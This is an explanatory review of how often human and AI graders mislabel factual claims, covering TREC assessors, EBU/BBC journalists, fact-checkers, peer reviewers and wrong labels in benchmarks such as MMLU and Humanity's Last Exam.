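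The sample probably makes grading look harder than it usually is, because a random sample would probably have contained more easy cases. This one included roughly equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and of claims that another AI judge had called relevant and irrelevant. But one of the researchers revised some labels after a check found blanks and rule violations, which may have raised the agreement.

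In the audit, one researcher agreed with VeriScore on 80% of the web labels and the other on 75%, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. It is therefore hard to say whether the program is less reliable than a second person.

### Trained assessors and citations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests for search systems. In the 2024 round, NIST's assessors checked whether the sources cited in AI answers supported what the answers said. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

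This may be the simplest grading task in the four studies. An assessor read one sentence and one cited passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. Yet the assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to only 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The published counts imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.33.

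The assessors were stricter than GPT-4o, labelling 35% of the pairs "no support" compared with its 18%. On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them avoid mistakes they would otherwise have made, or they may have deferred to the model.

#### Who was right when they disagreed

Another person then rejudged 537 of the disagreements from scratch.

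| How the assessors had worked | Third person agreed with GPT-4o | With the assessor | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing GPT-4o's label | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

If the third person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then the assessors working alone were wrong on about 30% of pairs and GPT-4o on about 22%. Both assumptions are doubtful. Nobody rechecked the labels on which the two sides agreed, as in the comparison between human graders and SAFE. The third person also leaned towards "full support", choosing it for half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support". Thakur and colleagues conclude that AI judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The results fit that view, but they depend heavily on how one person applied a three-point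 scale.

Because of the scale, the 30% also can't be compared with the crowd workers' 25%. Many of the disputes were over whether support was partial, and one person can reasonably call a passage partial support when another calls it full.

Other mistakes were plain. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage says the same, but the assessor chose "no support", which is a false alarm. Another answer said she began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. An assessor labelled this claim fully supported although the passage did not support it, which is a miss by the standard of this task. Thakur and colleagues say that assessors sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and suspect that they sometimes relied on what they already knew. They describe false alarms and misses but do not count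 them.

#### Rankings hold up better than labels

The assessors and GPT-4o often gave different labels but ranked the competing AI systems in a similar order. Kendall's tau between the rankings was above 0.79, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A system's score averages many labels, so a strict grader lowers every score without changing the order much.

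The 2025 round kept the three grades but used a different AI judge, GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a related task, judging how relevant a passage is to a question. Human and AI labels ranked whole systems in much the same order but matched less well on individual questions.

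A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can therefore tolerate a lot of grading error, as long as the graders treat both systems alike. Someone who publishes an error rate, or trains a model on the individual labels, can tolerate much less.

### How few studies separate false alarms from misses

Of the four studies, only the one with specialists gives a numerical limit on misses, and none gives a limit on the other kind of mistake. The table also includes the freelance fact-checkers hired by Min and colleagues, who rechecked some of the freelancers' "not supported" labels.

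| Graders and task | Overall result | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, sentences from Gemini | 75.1% right, later 82.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| PhD-level specialists, hidden items | 60.8% right | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 28% to 47% |
| Two researchers, claims with evidence supplied | 78% agreement on web support | Unknown | Unknown |
| NIST assessors, cited passages | 56% match with GPT-4o | Examples only | Examples only |
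| Freelance fact-checkers, biographies | 91% agreement | Unknown, but 3 of 30 "not supported" labels were wrong | Not checked |

None of these studies tested physicians, so the figures are a poor guide to how well doctors grade medical answers.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Jain and colleagues already have a reference label for every sentence their crowd workers judged, so they could calculate both rates without collecting more data. Huang and colleagues would only need to count the mistakes on true and false hidden items separately, although 23 true items would still give a very rough false alarm rate. The TREC organisers would have more to do, because someone would first need to recheck a sample of the labels on which the assessors and GPT-4o agreed.

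## When journalists, fact-checkers and AI critics wrongly call an answer false

Broadcasters and fact-checking charities publish verdicts on AI answers, often to criticise the companies behind them. Their graders usually know more about checking facts than crowd workers do, but we can't infer from that how often they wrongly call an answer false. The largest study of this kind, by the BBC and other public broadcasters, gives no error rate for its graders. Fact-checking organisations often rate the same claim differently but rarely reach opposite verdicts. The most direct evidence on how often expert critics get their facts wrong comes from peer review, where 4.8% of comments on papers in one field and 2.5% in another misstated the paper.

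### Journalists grading news answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters asked the free versions the same 30 news questions, with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (EBU and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

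The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, quotes, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed. A factual mistake counted as a "significant issue" if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers. The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) put that figure in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the share of false answers. The published counts give a much lower figure for problems with factual accuracy.

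| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The broadcasters' own accuracy figure is 20%, because it includes inaccurate quotes. Gemini did worst overall, mainly because of its sourcing, but it had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies, though its lead over Perplexity could be chance. An answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true. The 45% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the assistants fell short of the broadcasters' standards, but not of how often they were wrong.

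#### How the broadcasters checked their graders

The results contain only one rating per answer on each question, so there is no rate of agreement between raters. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of each kind of fault. Afterwards, a team at each broadcaster checked whether every significant issue had clear evidence and the correct category, and a central team then reviewed the data again.

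Reviewing every flagged fault should remove many false alarms, although the reviewers knew the original verdict and worked for the same broadcaster as the person who gave it. The methodology describes no similar review of answers that passed on accuracy. If the journalists missed a significant inaccuracy in 5% of those, the true share of answers with a significant inaccuracy would be about 21%, not 17%.

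The share of answers with a significant accuracy issue, including quotes, also varied a lot between broadcasters, from 8% at one to 40% at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so chance alone would put most broadcasters between roughly 13% and 27%. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter. The EBU and BBC think differences in how people applied the scale probably played a part. They could test this by having broadcasters that share a language, such as ARD and ZDF in Germany, rate some of each other's answers.

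Some of the criticisms are debatable. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the article it cited suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called the difference a very relevant nuance, but another journalist might have accepted the answer.

The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists assessed answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which is too large a drop to be luck. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be luck. The later answers are from May and June 2025, so even the newer figures are weak evidence about today's assistants.

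### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began its own benchmark in 2026. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, using benchmark answers they had written. The five criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

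The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An answer can therefore count as faulty even if it is right for someone in England.

Full Fact's summary of these findings gives no error rate for the people who marked the answers. Repeating the questions daily tests whether a chatbot is consistent, but it doesn't correct a mistake in a benchmark answer. If one benchmark answer was wrong, Full Fact would have marked correct answers to that question as faulty every day for ten weeks. Each of the 22 questions accounts for about 4.5% of the labels if all are equally common. Full Fact publishes the benchmark answers with the questions, and there are few enough for an outside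 expert to check them all.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the marking. On 28 August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given its staff misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that, in a test by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, popular chatbots had mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Both reports can be right because the chatbots were tested on different falsehoods.

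### When the right answer changes

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. ChatGPT still named him as pope in late May, so the Finnish broadcaster Yle was right to call that an error. The same answer would have been correct on 20 April.

Like the Japanese project, the EBU and BBC therefore had graders judge each answer by the facts on a stated date, the day the assistant wrote it. This can be hard when a story is changing quickly, because the journalist has to work out what was known at the time. Of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The published figures don't show whether journalists also made more mistakes when grading the earthquake answers.

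Professional fact-checkers run into the same problem. On 9 April 2021 the fact-checking website Snopes examined a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it "Unproven". Three days later PolitiFact, another American fact-checker, rated it "False". Both verdicts may have been right when they were published.

### How often fact-checking organisations disagree

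We can roughly test professional fact-checkers by comparing how two organisations rate the same statements. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker during the 2016 presidential campaign. It covered 1,178 checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, but only 77 statements appeared in both, according to Wikipedia's *Fact checking*. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on ratings in the middle of the scale, such as "Half True" and "Mostly False". An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52.

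That is low for trained people, but the basic form of kappa penalizes a disagreement between "True" and "Mostly True" as much as one between "True" and "False". Someone has to read the articles to see how many of the disagreements are real contradictions.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) did so for a much larger set in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They used software to match 749 claims that Snopes had checked between 2016 and 2022 with claims checked by PolitiFact. The two sites' ratings were identical for 521 claims and different for 228, which the researchers then reviewed by hand.

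| Why the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses more specific ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different parts of the story | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes wrote "Unproven" and PolitiFact wrote "False" at a different time | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Fact-checkers can rate the same claim differently because they focus on different things. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

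The one contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it "Mostly False". Carson's wording is ambiguous, so neither verdict is clearly a mistake.

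One contradiction in 749 pairs is impressive, but it is evidence of consistency more than accuracy. Lee and colleagues examined by hand only the pairs with different ratings. A quarter of those turned out to be different claims, and some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings may have been too. Both organisations mostly check dubious claims. Snopes rated only 29% of all its claims true or mostly true and PolitiFact 11%, so many pairs would get two false ratings by chance. The organisations also read each other's work, so they can share mistakes. PolitiFact's check of the DMX claim, for example, cited the Snopes article.

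These differences in rating matter when researchers use fact-checkers' verdicts to score AI. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact gave each of more than 6,000 claims. On the claims that Lee and colleagues matched, Snopes would have scored about 70% on a similar test, or 75% without the 57 pairs in which the two claims were different. A model could therefore score well below 100% on such a test without contradicting PolitiFact.

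### Expert critics who misread the paper

Peer reviewers are expert critics too, and readers can often check their claims about a paper against the paper itself. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 9,267 review comments, some written by people and some by AI systems, on 217 papers. The labels come from three earlier projects in which researchers and graduate students compared the comments with the papers. A comment counts as a factual error if it says something about the paper that the paper does not support, but not if it only shows poor judgment, such as making too much of a minor weakness.

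By this definition, 4.8% of comments on language-technology papers and 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers were factually wrong. The rate was higher for machine-learning papers, but that part of the dataset includes only comments that argue for a conclusion.

In almost all the errors in the language-technology reviews, the reviewer either misread something or complained that the paper lacked something it contained. One reviewer objected that the authors had tested their technique only on Gopher, a model that outsiders could not use, but an appendix reported results with OPT-6B, which outsiders could use. The mistake about Zamfir Arbore was similar, since the fact-checker apparently never opened the page with the evidence.

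These comments are short, with a median of 17 words, so a review can contain many of them. At an error rate of 4.8%, a review with 20 comments has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong comment if the errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in careless reviews, so the real chance is likely lower. The 4.8% is the share of comments that are wrong, whereas a false alarm rate would be the share of sound passages that were wrongly criticized.

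The experts who judged the reviewers can also be wrong. For the language-technology papers, two experts read each paper with its reviews and the authors' reply, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. Even with this unusually careful procedure, Song and colleagues found the expert's label questionable in 40% of a sample of errors that their automatic checker had missed. Questionable labels are probably much rarer in the full dataset, because this sample contained only cases where the checker and the expert disagreed.

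### AI critics and invented faults

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. But some of the bugs it reported did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

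AI critics still invent faults. In 2026, Song and colleagues built a checker for review comments. A language model first rewrites a comment as up to six plain statements, without seeing the paper under review. A second, cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

Among the 5% of language-technology comments that looked most suspicious, the checker found errors two to three times as often as random picking would. Only 4.8% of all comments were wrong, so about 10% to 14% of the flagged comments were wrong and the other 86% to 90% were false alarms. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in spring 2026, did little better than chance when it judged the comments by itself. Newer models may do better, but false alarms are hard to avoid when errors are this rare.

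Many of the false alarms began when the first model rewrote the reviewer's point. In 58% of those the researchers examined in the language-technology reviews, the model had added to the point, changed it or made it less clear. The second model then rejected a statement the reviewer had never made.

Such flags can still be useful if someone checks them. With the version of the system that reads a whole review at once, a person who checked the three most suspicious comments on each paper would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one. That is worth a few minutes' reading, but a journal that published the flags as verdicts would mostly be accusing reviewers who were right.

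### What fact-checkers publish about their own mistakes

Fact-checking organisations can answer much of this well because outsiders can see their reasoning. Snopes and PolitiFact publish an article with every rating, which let Lee and colleagues explain 228 differences. Crowd workers' labels often come with no explanation. Full Fact has a public page for feedback and corrections, and in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* it promises to let outsiders audit the benchmark and to publish the full results.

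Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact's rating scale, told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that "ratings aren't perfect". The same article describes choosing a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one. On that view, readers should give more weight to the text of a fact-check than to its rating, and researchers should be careful about using the rating to score a model.

A corrections page lists only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported, so it gives a minimum for the number of errors. To estimate its error rate, an organisation would have to get outsiders to re-grade a random sample of its verdicts.

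Well-documented cases of a broadcaster or fact-checking organisation publicly accusing an AI model of an error and later withdrawing the charge are hard to find. That may mean such mistakes are rare, or only that few people recheck the accusations. Peer review handles this better because authors can reply. When one reviewer complained that a machine-learning paper did not summarise its takeaways, the authors answered publicly that every experiment section ended with a summary. Broadcasters could similarly let AI companies contest flagged answers before publication.

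## Wrong labels in published factuality datasets and answer keys

Developers test chatbots and AI judges on public datasets whose reference labels came from people. When researchers re-check these datasets, they usually find that 3% to 20% of the labels are wrong or open to dispute. The figure depends heavily on which labels they re-check, and many studies look only at labels that conflict with an AI model's output. Correcting the labels tends to raise the scores of strong models, sometimes by ten points, but often barely changes their ranking.

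### Claims checked against documents

Many datasets pair a claim with a document and record whether the document supports it. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues compared AI judges on examples from 14 such datasets.

The researchers filtered the examples before looking for mistakes. A language model checked each claim without its document and removed vague ones, such as "The band will be inducted anyway", which doesn't identify the band. This removed about 42% of the claims, and a text-matching program removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. The researchers then balanced the sample so that half the labels were "supported", which left 1,749 examples.

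Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one of them disagreed with the human label. Another model then checked whether the explanation covered the whole claim, matched the verdict and was logically sound, and 344 examples passed all three checks. Two of the paper's authors read all 344, spending about four minutes on each.

| What the authors decided | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
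|---|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The AI model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Quoting the 34% as the error rate of these datasets would overstate it by a factor of five. The 6.7% and 9.1% are minimums for the sample, because nobody read the other 1,405 examples.

Seo and colleagues warn that these figures also aren't estimates for the original datasets. Removing vague claims probably lowered the share of ambiguous claims. Balancing the labels may have raised the share of wrong labels, because "unsupported" labels are more often wrong when they are rare, and a balanced sample contains more of them.

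The published counts before and after correction imply that at least 69 of the 117 wrong labels were false alarms. The screening may have contributed to this, because it could only find wrong labels that a language model had disagreed with, and the models tended to answer "supported". Without worked examples, most models gave that answer for roughly 80% or more of the ambiguous claims.

An example counted as ambiguous if either author saw a debatable point, or if the two still disagreed after a second look. In one article, the bookmaker Paddy Power says of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Careful people could disagree about whether that supports the claim that the company apologised. Another document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the claim is that they weigh around 198 on average. Calling that example ambiguous is generous to anyone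 who labelled the claim unsupported, so a few plain mistakes were probably counted as ambiguous.

#### What happened to the rankings

Seo and colleagues scored nine models before and after they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. The score is macro F1, the average of a model's F1 on supported claims and its F1 on unsupported ones. These were the top five:

| Model | Before | After |
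|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The important change is that MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind, so a developer choosing between them would have drawn the opposite conclusion. The half-point difference between MiniCheck and the Llama model could easily be due to chance.

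Some of MiniCheck's fall may come from how the labels were checked. The researchers corrected or removed only examples on which a general-purpose language model had disagreed with the human label. This will tend to help models that reason like the four screeners more than it helps a small specialised model. The researchers reduced this bias by leaving the screeners out of the comparison, but o1 and the Llama model are close relatives of two of them.

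On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and the much weaker Llama 8B scored 13.5, while a coin toss would have scored around 50. The scores are so low mainly because of the same selection, since an example could only get into this group if a language model had disagreed with its label. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets treat ambiguous claims differently, which may also contribute.

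### Four datasets and their error rates

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) re-checked a random sample of 160 examples from each of four datasets: MNBM (news summaries), BEGIN (chatbot replies based on Wikipedia), VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia passages) and PAWS (paraphrases). GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 labelled the examples. Where their combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors labelled the example again without seeing either verdict.

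| Dataset | Labels the AI models disputed | Labels found wrong | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Where the models' labels differed from the dataset's, the models were right 62% of the time in BEGIN but only 28% of the time in PAWS. Such a difference is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically.

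Every original label that the models agreed with was kept, so the error rates leave out any mistake that the people and the models shared. The re-checkers also found the work hard, agreeing on 76% of examples at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. Most of the labels they changed during those discussions went from consistent to inconsistent, which suggests that contradictions are easy to overlook on a first reading.

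#### A false alarm and a miss

A passage in VitaminC says the British government and the NHS "have set up a Coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital" for people returning from Wuhan. The claim paired with it says the NHS and the government set up such a facility at that hospital. The dataset labels the claim inconsistent with the passage, which is wrong because the claim restates the passage. Most of VitaminC's labels come from how its writers built each pair of claim and passage, not from a later check, so a mix-up at that stage could have gone unnoticed.

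The MNBM dataset wrongly labels a summary as consistent with its article. In the article, police in Yorkshire stopped a John Deere tractor at about five in the morning, and an inspector tweeted that a 15-year-old was "driving a tractor as a taxi for his drunk mates". The model-written summary described the boy as "driving a taxi on a night taxi", but the vehicle was a tractor and the article mentions no actual taxi.

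Among all the wrong labels that Nahum and colleagues found, 58% were false alarms and 42% were misses.

#### Models that learned the mistakes

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Part of this increase came from the method, because GPT-4 was one of the two models used to select labels for re-checking, and every correction moved a label towards their combined verdict. The comparison between SAFE and human graders had the same weakness, because it also re-graded only the disputes.

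But DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from 76% to 73% after the correction and dropped from second place to eighth of nine. It had learned how often the original graders chose "consistent", even where they chose it too rarely. A model that learns mistakes from its training labels scores higher than it should when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

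### Summaries that had passed as consistent

DeFacto is a dataset of news summaries in which graders explained what was wrong with each faulty one. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 random summaries that the graders had labelled consistent with their articles. A language model listed every possible error it could find, and the researchers reviewed the list. They confirmed errors in 128 summaries, or 26%.

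They also dropped summaries when they couldn't settle whether a suggested error was real. Their totals imply that they dropped 88 of the 500 for this reason and were satisfied with 284. The share of "consistent" labels that were wrong is therefore between 26%, if none of the 88 were faulty, and 43%, if all of them were.

That rate is much worse than the rates in the other datasets, for several reasons. It applies only to summaries labelled consistent, not to the whole dataset. One unsupported detail makes a whole summary inconsistent, so a long summary has many chances to be inconsistent. The original graders also had a different job. DeFacto was meant to study how feedback helps improve a summary, and pointing out one error is useful for that even if the grader doesn't mention another.

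The standard was also strict, since even a true detail counted as an error if the article didn't contain it. One summary, about two footballers joining Barrow on loan, added their first names when the article gave only their surnames. Someone who follows football might well accept that addition. The share of summaries containing something false could therefore be much lower than 26%.

One author checked each summary alone, although a second person repeated the work on 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time.

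### Telling ambiguity from error

In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues built a dataset that separates graders' errors from honest disagreement. Crowd workers rewrote yes-or-no questions from search engine users as about 10,700 different claims and judged the claims against Wikipedia passages. A passage got at least five labels if either of its first two graders thought it supported or refuted the claim. Graders could also mark their verdict as uncertain.

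The researchers looked for errors during the work. They reviewed about 12,500 finished tasks and corrected 400 of them, or 3.2%, counting only cases where a grader had broken the instructions, not differences of opinion. They reviewed careless graders more often than careful ones, so the rate across all the work was probably lower.

Graders disagreed far more often than 3.2% of the time. Where at least one grader had marked a verdict uncertain, the single most suitable label matched only 67% of graders' labels, compared with 93% in the rest of the dataset. Treating every minority label as a mistake would give the first group an apparent error rate of 33%.

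Many of the splits come from wording. One claim says that you can't have a skunk as a pet, and the passage says that keeping one is legal in Britain without a licence. Five of seven graders chose "refuted", one chose "supported" and one was neutral. The claim doesn't name a country, so the passage disproves it only for Britain. Another claim says Gibraltar's coins can be used in the UK. The passage says they sometimes circulate there, but not whether shops have to accept them, and the seven graders were split across all three labels.

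To test this more systematically, the researchers classified 384 examples by the kind of inference a reader had to make. Agreement was lowest when a claim was vague, left out a necessary detail or required a judgement about what was likely. Those categories and features such as length and negation explained about 37% of the variation in agreement. Carelessness could explain some of the rest, as could anything else the analysis left out.

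Glockner and colleagues treat every label in the finished dataset as a valid point of view, which is sometimes too generous. One claim says that Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office*, and the passage says he returned for a cameo in the series finale. Five graders chose "supported" and two chose "refuted". Season 9 was the last, so the claim is right. The two graders may not have known that, but not knowing a fact that anyone can look up isn't a different reading of the claim.

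A re-checker can treat a label as an error if no careful grader who followed the instructions could defend it. If the label is defensible, it is better to reword the claim or record that graders disagreed.

### MMLU's answer key

Like a claim label, an answer key can mislead because anyone who scores a model against it treats it as the truth. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, taken mostly from textbooks, exams and online quizzes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts re-checked 100 random questions from each subject. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, sorts the faults into five types.

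| Type of fault | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without showing it |
| Unclear options | Part of a chemistry question has become option A, and option D is missing |
| No correct answer | Someone cut five options to four and lost the right one |
| Several correct answers | Another option means the same as the one in the key |
| Wrong answer in the key | The original exam says B and MMLU says C |

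The answer key for one formal logic question accepts $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$, which means "F and L, and not C", but wrongly rejects $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$. The two formulas are equivalent because brackets make no difference in a string of "ands". Both are true only when F and L are true and C is false. A model that chooses the version without brackets loses a point for a correct answer.

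The experts looked for the original source of each question where they could, which makes their corrections more reliable than a second opinion. Many of the faults came from copying. In virology, 57% of the questions had a fault, and roughly a third of all the virology questions had a wrong answer in the key. Many of those were simple questions, such as one asking for the description of a pandemic, and the researchers suspect that someone miscopied the answers from the textbook.

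More than 9% of the 5,700 re-checked questions had a fault, but Gema and colleagues estimate only 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. The figures differ because the sample has the same number of questions from every subject, while the full benchmark has many more in some than in others. For example, one subject could have 200 questions, half of them faulty, and another 1,800, with 5% faulty. The average of the two rates would be 27.5%, but only 190 of the 2,000 questions, or 9.5%, would be faulty.

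The 6.49% includes unclear questions, so the share with a wrong answer in the key is lower.

#### A ranking that moved less than it seems

Faulty keys clearly depressed every model's virology score. Scores rose from around 58% to around 90% after the researchers removed the faulty questions. The change in rankings is weak evidence about which model is better at virology. Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first, but the first ranking covers dozens of models and the second covers only ten. Among those ten, it moved from eighth to a tie for first with three others. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and Llama led the next group by one question.

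In two subjects, professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised MMLU's answers, including the wrong ones. That is a reasonable suspicion for formal logic. In law, many of the faults are milder, since the questions assume American law without saying so. A model that makes the same assumption can give the expected answer without having seen it before.

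### Humanity's Last Exam

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. People reviewed a question only if leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly. Reviewers with advanced degrees then judged whether the question was suitable, but under their instructions they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than about five minutes.

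Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong answer in the key. If the models solve 60% of the 950 questions with correct keys, the filter removes 570 and keeps 380. The models will almost never match a wrong key, so nearly all 50 questions with wrong keys remain, and they now make up about 12% of the dataset. Only a thorough human review can then remove them.

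In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human expert reviews and an AI tool that searches scientific papers. It estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the answers.

One of its example questions is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists have made only a few atoms at a time and whose atoms last less than a millisecond. Chemists predict that oganesson would be solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other members of its group, so it may be neither a gas nor noble. The question's author could reply that oganesson sits in the noble gas column, but a trick question like this tests whether a model guesses what the author had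 in mind.

The exam's organisers responded with their own review and estimated that experts disagree with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the public set. The 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could both be right, because the two groups reviewed different selections of questions and asked somewhat different things. An answer can conflict with one published paper and still satisfy most experts. Even 18% is large for a test on which the best models then scored well under 50%.

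#### HLE-Verified

The fullest re-check, Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written explanation separately, and several AI models tried each question eight times. Alibaba's own reviewers then decided which questions to pass, and passed 668 unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and the reviewers settled on final versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

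Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain questions often come from engineering, the humanities and physics, and many are uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

The scores give a rough idea of how many repairs mattered.

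| Model | Original, all questions | Repaired, all questions | Gain on questions with a changed question or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 29.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 30.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 38.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 34.0 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 34.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 39.6 points |
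| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 34.8 points |

These scores cover only questions without images. For five of the seven models, the overall gain is 26% of the gain on changed questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, about 26% of the questions must have had a change to the question or the answer, well below the 46% that count as repaired.

Some of those changes only fixed notation, but others corrected substantive errors. One chemistry question, about a protein bound to lipids, gave molecular masses that couldn't add up, so it could not be answered until the reviewers corrected them.

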